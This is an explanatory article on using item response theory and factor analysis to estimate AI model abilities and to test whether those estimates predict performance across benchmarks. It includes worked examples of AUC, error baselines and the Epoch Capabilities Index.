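# Whether AI Ability Estimates Transfer Across Benchmarks

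## Ability scores and the statistical models behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Each question or task is called an item and is usually marked right or wrong, and the main result is the percentage of items a model got right. Developers, customers and regulators read this percentage as a sign of broader skill, such as in mathematics or programming, and expect it to indicate how the model would do on tests it has not taken. In recent years, researchers have borrowed statistical methods from educational testing to give that expectation a stronger basis. These methods turn a record of right and wrong answers into an ability estimate, a number (or a short list of numbers) meant to describe what a model can do beyond the items it answered. Researchers then use the estimate to predict results on other benchmarks. The word "transfer" covers several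 kinds of prediction, and how well the estimate works depends heavily on which kind they attempt.

### What a percentage leaves out

Stanford University's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on what test scores can support, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly to separate two inferences. The first is about how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Its 86% score is a fair estimate of that, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise. The second is about a hidden property such as reasoning ability, and from there about how the model would do on differently worded items, in other formats and in real use. A larger sample doesn't strengthen this second inference. For example, a coding benchmark may rank models the same way on every run but measure only which of them saw the solutions during training.

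A more basic problem is that a percentage score depends on the test as much as on the test-taker. A score of 86% on easy items may reflect less skill than 40% on hard ones, but the percentages alone don't show whether it does. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by describing the items as well as the models, so that a score accounts for the kind of items that produced it.

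### The one- and two-parameter formulas

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on the item's properties. The simplest member, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker succeeds 50% of the time. For an AI model of ability 1, an item of difficulty 0 leaves a gap of 1, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. An item of difficulty 2 leaves a gap of −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + e^1), or about 27%. The model would therefore score around 73% on a benchmark full of the easier items and around 27% on one full of the harder items, with no change in its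 ability.

The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each item, also known as its discrimination:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, the formula is the same as before. A slope of 2 changes the two chances in the example to 88% and 12%, and a slope of 0.5 changes them to 62% and 38%. An item with a steep slope separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. When the slope is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, which often means the item is faulty. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-slope items had incorrect answer labels. For multiple-choice tests, a three-parameter version also sets a minimum chance of a correct answer, around 25% for items with four options, because even random guesses are sometimes right.

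These models come from the testing of people. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) traces them from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 worked out how to place subjective judgments on a numerical scale, to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, whose 1960 book supplied the rationale for a formula that others had already written down. Exams such as the GRE and GMAT have for years used IRT to choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, according to *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), which also cites a 2019 application of IRT to machine-learning algorithms. A 2021 study by Rodriguez and colleagues was among the first to use IRT on language systems. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as showing that IRT ranks language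 models more reliably than average accuracy does and can identify the informative items.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

At the start nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties. Both have to come out of the same table of answers, with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. A toy table is enough to show how (1 is right, 0 is wrong):

| | Item P | Item Q | Item R | Item S | Total |
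|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The fitting procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at 0. The one-parameter formula then predicts a 50% chance of a right answer everywhere, so each AI model should get two items right. Model A got three, so its ability is raised, and Model D's is lowered because it got only one. Items P and Q each received three right answers instead of the expected two, so their difficulties go down, while those of R and S go up. The procedure then recomputes the predictions and repeats the adjustments until the predicted and actual totals match in every row and column. Truong and Koyejo derive this rule from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under a given set of abilities and difficulties.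 The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's ability is the sum of actual minus predicted answers in that model's row. In this example, the fitted abilities are about 1.58, 0, 0 and −1.58, and the difficulties are about −1.38 for P and Q and 1.38 for R and S.

Models B and C get the same ability estimate, although B solved the two easy items and C solved one easy and one hard. In the one-parameter model, the estimates for test-takers who answer the same items depend only on how many they get right. In the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's slope. Suppose a test has one item with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another with difficulty 2 and slope 2. An AI model that solves only one of them scores 50% either way, but its best-fitting ability is about 1.05 if it solves the first and about 2.1 if it solves the second.

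A new model does not need to attempt every item. If the toy difficulties stay fixed and a new Model E attempts only items P and R, getting P right and R wrong, its best-fitting ability is 0. The formula then gives E an 80% chance of answering Q correctly and a 20% chance for S, though it has attempted neither. Hofmann and colleagues apply the same method on a larger scale, fitting the item parameters to the results of 102 language models and then holding those parameters fixed while they estimate the abilities of models outside the group.

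Real tables are larger, and some are incomplete. One that Truong and Koyejo use, from a public leaderboard for open models, has 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. Stanford University's *Data* describes a table for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench with 72 models and 1,055 problems. It is 88.8% full because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. A fit can skip the empty cells, but they are not randomly distributed. They are in the rows of older models, which tend to be weaker. In tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and handles errors, so the estimated "ability" partly reflects the scaffold.

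Estimating abilities and item difficulties together has a known bias. Each model's ability is estimated from only one answer per item, and the resulting errors bias the difficulty estimates, however many models are added. Truong and Koyejo consider this bias small in practice for benchmarks of more than 100 items. For shorter tests, analysts can treat the abilities as draws from a bell curve and average over them, a method called marginal estimation. A separate problem arises when a model answers every item correctly. Its predicted total is always below its actual total, so the estimated ability increases without limit. The usual solution is a prior, a starting assumption that abilities cluster around some average, and Krumdick and colleagues include one in their fits.

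### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the toy example leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The predictions therefore stay the same, and both versions fit any data equally well. The analyst has to fix the zero by making the difficulties average 0 (as above), making the abilities average 0, or setting the difficulty of one chosen item to 0. In the two-parameter model, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes gives the same predictions. The common convention is to give abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

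An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the AI models that someone chose to include in the table. An ability of 1 from a mathematics table and an ability of 1 from a coding table therefore need not be comparable. An analyst needs shared items or shared test-takers to put them on one scale. This is routine in education, and *Item response theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists linking two tests among the theory's standard uses.

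On an ability scale, as on the Celsius scale, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so an AI model with ability 2 is not twice as able as one with ability 1. Stanford University's *Models*, a chapter on the formulas, explains that a one-unit lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item in the one-parameter model, but by an amount that depends on the item's slope in the two-parameter model. The analyst is therefore assuming that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in ability.

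The one-parameter structure can be tested, and more directly with AI models than with people. People remember questions, but an AI model can answer the same item hundreds of times from a clean start, which gives a direct estimate of its chance of success. Researchers can then check whether the models keep the same order on every item and whether the distances between them stay the same. If one model beats another on mathematics but loses to it on coding, a single ability score for each model cannot account for both results.

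### Several abilities at once

Multidimensional IRT (MIRT) handles that case by turning ability into a list of numbers, θ1 to θd, and giving each item a matching list of weights, or loadings, k1 to kd. In the form that Krumdick and colleagues set out:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k1θ1 + k2θ2 + … + kdθd − b)))

Suppose Model M has ability 2 in mathematics and 0 in coding, Model N has ability 1 in each, and every item has a slope and difficulty of 1. On an item that draws only on mathematics, M has a 73% chance of answering correctly and N has a 50% chance. On a pure coding item, M has a 27% chance and N has a 50% chance. On an item that draws half on each skill, both have a 50% chance. A benchmark made only of these mixed items could not distinguish the two models, and a single ability fitted to it would predict equal coding scores for them.

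The weighted sum assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which may be false for tasks that need both. The axes are also partly arbitrary, because rotating the abilities and loadings together leaves every weighted sum unchanged. A name like "mathematics" therefore comes from an analyst who looked at which items load on an axis. Some methods constrain the axes in advance, for instance with a Q-matrix, which is a table of the skills each item requires, or with the nested MIRT model of Krumdick and colleagues, in which one general ability contributes to every item.

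Hofmann and colleagues got better results by fitting a separate single ability for each of their six benchmarks than by using multidimensional fits or one ability across all six. But they wanted to track AI models through training, so their comparison does not establish which kind of fit best predicts performance on one benchmark from results on another.

### Methods for whole-benchmark scores

Item-level IRT needs each AI model's answer to every item, but developers often publish only totals. Factor analysis and principal component analysis (PCA) can use those totals, arranged in a table with one percentage per model per benchmark.

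A factor is an unobserved variable that analysts infer from the way scores on different tests rise and fall together. Factor analysis writes the score X on benchmark j as a weighted sum of factors F plus a remainder ε that is peculiar to that benchmark:

X_j = λ_j1 F_1 + λ_j2 F_2 + … + λ_jK F_K + ε_j

The weights λ are again loadings. With a single factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst starts with the observed correlations and finds loadings that would produce them.

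PCA finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across AI models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It does not model hidden causes of the scores. The course text *Multivariate Analysis I* accordingly treats a principal component as an overall index and a factor as a construct to measure. Components and factors often look alike in practice, but factor analysis puts noise and each benchmark's peculiarities in the remainder ε, while PCA includes them in its components.

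Factor analysis and IRT are closely related. Truong and Koyejo show that the Rasch model, a simple IRT model, is a one-factor model with a logistic curve, in which every loading equals 1. In common use, factor analysis fits straight lines to benchmark totals, while IRT fits logistic curves to answers on individual items. A straight line can predict an impossible score, such as 104%, but a logistic curve cannot. Totals also don't show which items are hard or broken, and they give no way to estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen items. However, far more totals are public than item-level answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to scores from dozens of benchmarks, depends on this wider coverage.

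Neither approach can use correlations alone to establish what a factor is. Stanford University's chapter on validity gives the standard example, in which two distinct but related abilities can imply exactly the same correlations among test scores as one general ability with some more specific ones. A one-factor model can therefore fit well for quite different reasons, and those reasons have different implications for when its predictions should fail.

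### Three settings for transfer

Transfer is easiest to achieve for a new AI model on a calibrated target, a benchmark whose difficulty and slope are already known from other models' results. Model E's predicted 80% on item Q was an example. The forecaster needs some answers from the new model, and needs the target's item properties on the same scale as those of the items the new model has answered. In practice, enough earlier models must have taken both sets of items. Krumdick and colleagues work in this setting, with results for 65 language models on 163 tasks. In each trial, all the answers from 55 of the models are available. The other 10 answer a few items from some tasks, and the statistical model predicts their results on the remaining tasks. The paper calls this extrapolation. The target tasks are new to the 10 models, but the difficulty of each item is already known from the other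 55.

An uncalibrated target is a benchmark whose items no model has yet answered. If the toy table gains a new item T, model E still has ability 0, but its chance of answering T correctly could be 80% (if T is as easy as P) or 20% (if T is as hard as R). A more precise ability estimate would not help, because the missing information is T's difficulty. That has to come from outside the table, either by assuming that new items resemble old ones or by predicting difficulty from their content. Truong and colleagues think such predictions are feasible in restricted domains but not yet in general. For school reading tests, they cite a correlation of 0.77 between predicted difficulties and those measured on pupils. Results on AI benchmarks are mixed. Truong and Koyejo compared pairs of questions with almost identical meaning, as measured by a numerical representation of their text, and found that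 success on one could go with either success or failure on the other. But a predictor trained on the same kind of representation distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance on held-out items.

Test designs that sound like this second setting may be easier. In one scheme for "unseen items" in the code that Truong and Koyejo provide, 30% of the answers to each held-out item remain visible. The fit uses these answers, which come from established models, to estimate the item's properties before predicting the other 70%.

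A third claim is that an ability fitted in one domain can predict results in another, such as from mathematics to coding, from English to Thai, or from tests of skill to tests of safety. The forecaster needs the target's difficulties on the first domain's scale and some reason to think that AI models compare with one another in the same way in both domains. Suppose Model M's ability is 2 when fitted on mathematics alone. For a coding item of difficulty 1, the forecast chance of success is then 73%, but the true chance is 27%, and the mathematics results could not have revealed the error. If earlier models have results in both domains, an analyst can estimate how the two abilities relate and correct for it, but otherwise the analyst has to guess the relation.

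In theory, IRT's ability estimates do not depend on which items a test-taker answered, which is why IRT has a reputation for solving this problem. Truong and colleagues stress that this property, called invariance, holds only when the statistical model is correctly specified, and that it fails when researchers fit one ability to responses that depend on several. They also expect more trouble with AI models than with human examinees, because differences in architecture and training data can make an item harder for one family of models than for another of equal ability. When a benchmark is new and covers a new domain, nobody has measured how hard its items are or checked that they require the ability estimated on earlier benchmarks.

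## How transfer between benchmarks is measured

Researchers test transfer by hiding some of the results, predicting them from the rest, and scoring the predictions. The two most common scores are AUC, which measures whether the predictions put items in the right order, and mean absolute error (MAE), which measures how far predicted percentages are from actual ones. Both scores can be good for reasons unrelated to the ability estimate, and AUC for a single AI model often doesn't depend on that estimate.

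### AUC on five items

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots true alarms against false alarms. Equivalently, if each item an AI model got right is paired with each item it got wrong, AUC is the share of pairs in which the item it got right had the higher predicted chance of success, with ties counting as half. A perfect ordering gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means more pairs are ordered wrongly than correctly.

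Suppose a model attempts five items of known difficulty and gets three right and two wrong. The table gives the one-parameter predictions for three possible values of its ability.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Prediction at ability −2 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Prediction at ability 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% |
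| Prediction at ability 2 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 81% |
| Actual answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. At ability 0, item 1 has a higher prediction than items 2 and 5, which the model got wrong, so two pairs are in the correct order. Items 3 and 4 each have a higher prediction than item 5 but a lower one than item 2, which adds two correct pairs and two incorrect ones. Four of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

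### Why per-model AUC does not test the ability estimate

The AUC is also 0.67 at abilities −2 and 2, although the predicted scores are 19% and 81%. In the one-parameter model, changing the ability doesn't change the AUC for any set of answers, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. The predicted chance of success depends only on θ − b and rises with it. If item 1 is easier than item 2, then b1 < b2, so θ − b1 > θ − b2 and item 1 gets the higher prediction at every value of θ.

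In this statistical model, per-model AUC measures how well the item difficulties predict which items an AI model answers correctly. On a calibrated target, the difficulties come from other models' answers, so a high AUC means that the new model tends to fail the same items those models failed. A forecaster could get the same AUC without seeing any of the new model's answers.

A forecaster has to assume item difficulties when the target benchmark is uncalibrated. If all items get the same difficulty and slope, the predictions for a given model are all the same, every pair of items is a tie, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on mathematics items under this assumption, so their one-ability IRT baseline has an AUC of 0.500. The baseline would have the same AUC even if a single ability described all 41 models perfectly, so this result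 isn't evidence against a single ability. Their method, which scores around 0.8, uses a Q-matrix, so its predictions can differ between items that need different skills even when the assumed difficulties are the same.

The proof assumes equal slopes and a single ability. In the two-parameter model, an item with slope 1 and difficulty 0 and an item with slope 2 and difficulty 1 have the same predicted chance of a correct answer at ability 2. The first item is easier below that ability, and the second is easier above it. Ability can therefore affect per-model AUC, but only by reversing pairs like this one. In a multidimensional model, the predicted order of items partly depends on an AI model's relative strength in mathematics and coding. To test a single ability estimate directly, an analyst can pair AI models that got an item right with AI models that got the same item wrong. Both models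 in a pair face the same difficulty, so the comparison depends only on the order of their abilities.

### AUC pooled over many models

Researchers often pool the answers of many models before forming the pairs, which makes a high AUC much easier to get. Suppose a strong model gets four of five items right and a weak one gets one of five right. A forecaster who knows nothing about the items predicts 80% for every answer by the strong model and 20% for every answer by the weak one. The predictions for each model are all tied, so each model's AUC is 0.5. The pooled table has five right answers and five wrong ones, which make 25 pairs. Sixteen pairs match a right answer from the strong model with a wrong answer from the weak one, and the forecaster ranks all of them correctly. Eight pairs are ties within one model, which count as half each, and the forecaster ranks the remaining pair backwards.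 The pooled AUC is 20/25, or 0.80.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, write the general case as a formula. Take a successful attempt by agent a on task t and a failed attempt by agent a′ on task t′. The one-parameter model orders them correctly when

θ_a − θ_a′ > b_t − b_t′

If every task has the same assumed difficulty, the right-hand side is zero, and the pooled AUC is the chance that the successful agent has the higher estimated ability. Krsteski and Meyer measured the effect using results from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. The difficulties fitted to the actual results gave an AUC of 0.937. Replacing each task's difficulty with its benchmark's average still gave 0.806, even though this removes all differences in difficulty within a benchmark. Giving every task the same difficulty gave 0.715. Shuffling the fitted difficulties among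 tasks lowered the AUC to 0.610, because wrong difficulties disrupt the order that the abilities alone would produce.

A forecaster can also do well by knowing about the tasks and nothing about the agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report both baselines for coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics*. Using each agent's average success rate on other tasks as the prediction gave AUCs between 0.656 and 0.732 on four benchmarks. Using each task's average success rate among other agents gave 0.852 and 0.839 on the two benchmarks where they tried it. An AUC of 0.8 may therefore be a large improvement over the simplest baseline in a test with new tasks, but worse than the simplest baseline in a test with new agents.

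Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a pooled AUC into its two sources:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between groups)

Here λ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. If each AI model is a group, and M models answer the same number of items with equal accuracy, λ is 1/M. With 41 models, about 2% of the pairs would compare two answers from the same model, so a pooled AUC would depend very little on how items are ordered within each model.

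In Bulut's own data, each group is a mathematics problem attempted many times. Earlier researchers had reported that signals from the first few words of a model's reasoning predict whether it will succeed. Bulut closely reconstructed one such predictor. Its AUC was 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem, because it had mostly identified which problems were easy.

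Averaging per-model AUCs avoids this confusion but requires choosing weights. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how models perform on harder variations of the same problem, weights each group by its number of right–wrong pairs and drops groups with no such pairs. Under that rule, a model with 50 right answers out of 100 contributes 2,500 pairs, a model with 98 contributes 196, all involving the same two mistakes, and a model with a perfect score contributes none. The strongest models, whose results forecasters may care about most, can therefore have the least influence on the average.

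### Absolute error, explained variance and their baselines

MAE does depend on the ability estimate. To compute it, Krumdick and colleagues average the predicted chances over the items in a task, take the gap between that average and the model's actual score, and average the gaps over tasks. In the five-item example, the error is 41 points at ability −2, 10 points at ability 0 and 21 points at ability 2. But errors on single items can cancel, so predicting 60% for all five items gives an error of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

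Some MAEs are calculated on individual answers rather than whole scores, and the two versions aren't comparable. If a model's true chance of answering an item correctly is 50%, even a perfect forecast is off by 0.5 every time, because the answer is either right or wrong. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 0.21 to 0.35 on held-out observations from a public leaderboard, alongside AUCs of 0.73 to 0.95. MAE and AUC can rank statistical models differently. In that paper, a model with a single general factor had an AUC of 0.90 and an error of 0.23, while a version in which the general factor acts through separate benchmark factors had a better AUC (0.94) but a slightly worse error (0.24).

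Whether a given MAE is good depends on how much the scores vary. A small table of percentage scores shows why:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 84 | 56 | 40 | 60 |
| Model G | 66 | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| Model H | 60 | 44 | 16 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Predicting 50 for every score gives an MAE of 14.7 points. Predicting each benchmark's average (70, 50 or 30) reduces it to 7.6 without using any information about individual models. Adding each model's lead or deficit, so that Model F gets 80, 60 and 40, reduces it to 2.7. A method with an MAE of 7 on this table would therefore capture almost no information about the models. These errors are understated because each average includes the score being predicted. A fair baseline averages only the other models' scores. For Model F in mathematics, it predicts 63, the average of 66 and 60,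 which is 21 points too low.

Explained variance, or R-squared, has a baseline built in:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors of a constant forecast)

The constant is normally the average of all the scores. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, the constant forecast has an R² of 0, and a forecast with a larger sum of squared errors than the constant has a negative R². In the table, the constant forecast of 50 has a sum of squared errors of 3,096. The benchmark averages have a sum of 696, so their R² is 0.78, although they use no information about the models. The forecast that also uses model strength has a sum of 96 and an R² of 0.97. Its R² falls to 0.86 when the benchmark averages replace the constant as the baseline. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks nearly always produces a high R² against the constant, so the comparison with benchmark averages is more informative. The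 squared correlation between forecasts and scores, which is also often called R², is even more lenient, since it equals 1 even when every forecast is exactly 20 points too high.

The right baseline depends on whether the target benchmark is calibrated. If it is, the simplest baseline is the benchmark's average over other models, which any method should beat. Krumdick and colleagues also use a stronger baseline, a separate regression for each target task, trained to predict the score on that task directly from answers on the observed items. If the target is uncalibrated, no average exists yet, so Ge and colleagues use each model's success rate on the earlier benchmarks. This baseline gave pooled AUCs of only 0.571 and 0.637 on two held-out benchmarks.

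Krumdick and colleagues score predictions on 128 held-out items per task, so even a forecaster who knew a model's long-run success rate would make some error. If that rate were exactly 50%, the forecast would miss the model's score on 128 randomly drawn items by about 3.5 points on average. This is about half the error of the paper's best method, which is just under 7 points after 16 answers. Studies that predict a score from a sample of the items that make up the score don't have this minimum error, because the error falls to zero once the sample includes every item.

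### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated when the predicted chances match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right should be right. Analysts check this by sorting predictions into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate. (The term "calibrated target" uses the word in a different sense.)

Predictions can be well ordered but poorly calibrated. In *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026), a paper on vocabulary difficulty for language learners, the predicted difficulties broadly followed the true order but bunched toward the middle of the scale, so the differences between easy and hard words were too small. Halving every difficulty in the five-item example would have a similar effect. At ability 0, the prediction for the easiest item would fall from 88% to 73% and the prediction for the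 hardest would rise from 12% to 27%, with no change in AUC. On a benchmark of items as hard as item 5, the predicted score would be 15 percentage points too high.

A baseline forecaster who predicts the overall success rate for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, so calibration needs to be read together with a measure of how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. For transfer, calibration also needs to be checked on each benchmark separately, because forecasts that are 20 points too high in coding and 20 points too low in mathematics can look well calibrated when pooled.

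### Model strength, benchmark difficulty and interaction

The three-by-three table also shows how much there is for a more detailed ability estimate to explain. Each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the model's lead or deficit, the benchmark's lead or deficit, and a remainder. For Model F in coding, these are 50 + 10 + 0 − 4 = 56. The remainder of −4 is the model-by-benchmark interaction, meaning that Model F does 4 points worse in coding than its general strength and the benchmark's general difficulty would suggest. The nine remainders are:

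| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Model G | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Model H | 0 | +4 | −4 |

Squaring each part and adding up over the nine scores splits the total variation:

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model strength | 3 × (10² + 0² + 10²) | 600 | 19% |
| Benchmark difficulty | 3 × (20² + 0² + 20²) | 2,400 | 78% |
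| Interaction | 6 × 4² | 96 | 3% |

One number per model can account for the first row, and one number per benchmark can account for the second. Only the interaction could justify giving each model several abilities, and some of it may be noise. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on a test of 100 randomly chosen items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The error is slightly smaller for scores nearer 0 or 100. If all nine scores came from separate 100-item tests and the models had no special strengths or weaknesses, noise alone would give an expected interaction sum of squares of about 86, only slightly below the observed 96. With 1,000 items per test, the expected noise would be about 9, so an observed 96 would mostly reflect real differences.

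The figure of 86 is somewhat too high if all the models answer the same items, as they usually do. An unusually easy draw of items then raises every model's score, and most of that effect is counted as benchmark difficulty. To separate noise from interaction, the analyst needs more than the nine percentages, either the number of items in each test or repeated results. For single items, repeated runs are necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by AI judges, notes that with one run per combination of system, item and judge, the three-way interaction cannot be distinguished from noise.

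An apparent strength of 3 or 4 points on a short test is weak evidence of a separate ability. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked whether a small subset of a benchmark ranks pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They counted a method of selecting items as consistent if its ranking was right at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method could consistently rank models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 items, and at that size choosing items at random did about as well as the specialised methods.

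The shares vary widely in real tables. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the contributor who submitted the model accounted for 9%. Interactions between the benchmark and the model's contributor, architecture or type of tuning added up to about 15%. Another 15% was a residual that mixes noise with anything these categories miss. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the random variance on four benchmarks to the interaction between model and benchmark. It estimates how reliably the combined results rank the models at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. With so few models and benchmarks, the average score could be useless or very good for ranking them.

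### Three kinds of spread

A result such as "MAE 8.0 ± 0.1" is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. Papers use the same notation, and often the same word, "variance", for three different things:

| Spread over | What changes | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fits | Random seeds or random splits of the same data | The result of rerunning the same study |
| AI models | The model whose results the method predicts | The error for another model |
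| Benchmark pairs | The source of the ability estimate and the target of the prediction | The error on another benchmark |

Suppose a method predicts three target benchmarks with errors of 3, 6 and 15 points, and refitting it with new random seeds moves each error by about 0.2. The average error is 8 points. This average varies by about 0.1 between fits, but the standard deviation across the targets is 6.2. Both "8.0 ± 0.1" and "8.0 ± 6.2" are correct, but only the larger figure is relevant to someone who wants to apply the method to a fourth benchmark.

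Refitting more times can't show whether the method would work on other AI models or benchmarks. Every fit uses the same ones, so the spread between fits doesn't reflect anything peculiar to them. If the method works only because the three target benchmarks resemble their sources, it will succeed in every fit and still fail on a target that is unlike its sources.

Prediction accuracy can vary much more between benchmarks than between random splits or seeds. Krsteski and Meyer predicted task difficulty from task descriptions and measured success by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. With one standard regression method, the correlation was 0.454 ± 0.034 over ten random splits of the tasks, but 0.277 ± 0.259 when they held out whole benchmarks. A benchmark one standard deviation below that second average would have a correlation close to zero, which readers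 could not infer from the ± 0.034. In Ge and colleagues' study, the AUC of the combined predictor varied by between 0.003 and 0.014 over 20 random seeds, but ranged from 0.763 to 0.841 across four benchmarks. On the benchmark with the lowest AUC, it fell from 0.763 to 0.674 when the training data came only from other benchmarks.

Rerunning AI models can also make their scores seem more reliable than they are. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks. Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variance in results on single items. Item difficulty and the interactions of models with benchmarks and items explained far more, and about a quarter remained unexplained. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score on every run, but its score on 100 items could still differ from its score on another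 100.

Averaging can also hide how much errors vary between AI models. Krumdick and colleagues repeat their test 20 times, each time with 10 newly chosen random test models. If errors vary independently from model to model, the average error over 10 models varies only about a third as much as the error for one. The spread over the 20 repeats would then understate how large the error could be for a developer with one new model.

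Zhang and colleagues' design includes all three kinds: ten random splits of the items within each benchmark, a separate AUC for each of the 41 models, and six ordered pairs of source and target benchmarks. However, the six pairs come from only three mathematics benchmarks, two of which are versions of the same test. Each benchmark appears in four of the six pairs, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than six unrelated pairs would.

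## The case for one general ability

Some researchers hold that one number per AI model is enough for most benchmark predictions. The best-known such number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because the index is meant to measure a broad capability that helps with many tasks. A model that excels in only one narrow field can therefore get a low score.

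### Why one number might be enough

Defenders of a single scale accept that AI models are better at some things than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities and that they chose one for simplicity. They claim it still predicts benchmark scores well because most models' special strengths are small compared with the differences in overall strength between models. Epoch AI gives a similar motivation, citing a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks.

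Another argument for using one ability is practical: there are too few scores to estimate more. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of their table was empty and the average model had about seven scores. Their fit needs one capability per model plus a difficulty and a slope per benchmark. After fixing the zero and the unit, that leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. Adding a second ability for every model and a second loading for every benchmark would bring the total to around 470, with fewer than three scores for each. Many of the second abilities would then be estimated from only three or four scores, and a good part of what they captured would be noise.

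The third advantage of a common scale is that it can compare models of very different ability. A single benchmark can't compare a weak old model with a strong new one, because one of them will score near 0% or near 100%. A common scale can link the two through other models and benchmarks, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

### How the index links benchmarks

The ECI uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

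expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, the ECI itself. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks run from easy to very hard, models learn to solve them a few at a time and the slope is shallow. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores climb quickly once models reach that level.

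A small example shows how the links work. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model J | 50% | not tested |
| Model K | 73% | 27% |
| Model L | not tested | 73% |

Model J scores 50% on benchmark X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model K scores 73% on X, so its capability is 10 points above X's difficulty. K also scores 27% on benchmark Y, so Y's difficulty is 10 points above K's capability. Model L's capability is 10 points above Y's difficulty. L is therefore 30 points ahead of J, though they have no test in common, and the formula predicts that L would score 95% on X and J would score 12% on Y.

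This chain depends entirely on Model K. If X tests mathematics, Y tests coding, and K is 10 points better at coding than its mathematics suggests, then the fit underestimates Y's difficulty by 10 points. It also underestimates the coding ability of L, and of every other model that took only Y, by the same amount. Linking the benchmarks through many models reduces this error, as long as those models aren't all relatively stronger in the same subject. Ho and colleagues therefore drop any model with three or fewer scores. When they varied this threshold, the results stayed much the same, though looser thresholds let in more outliers.

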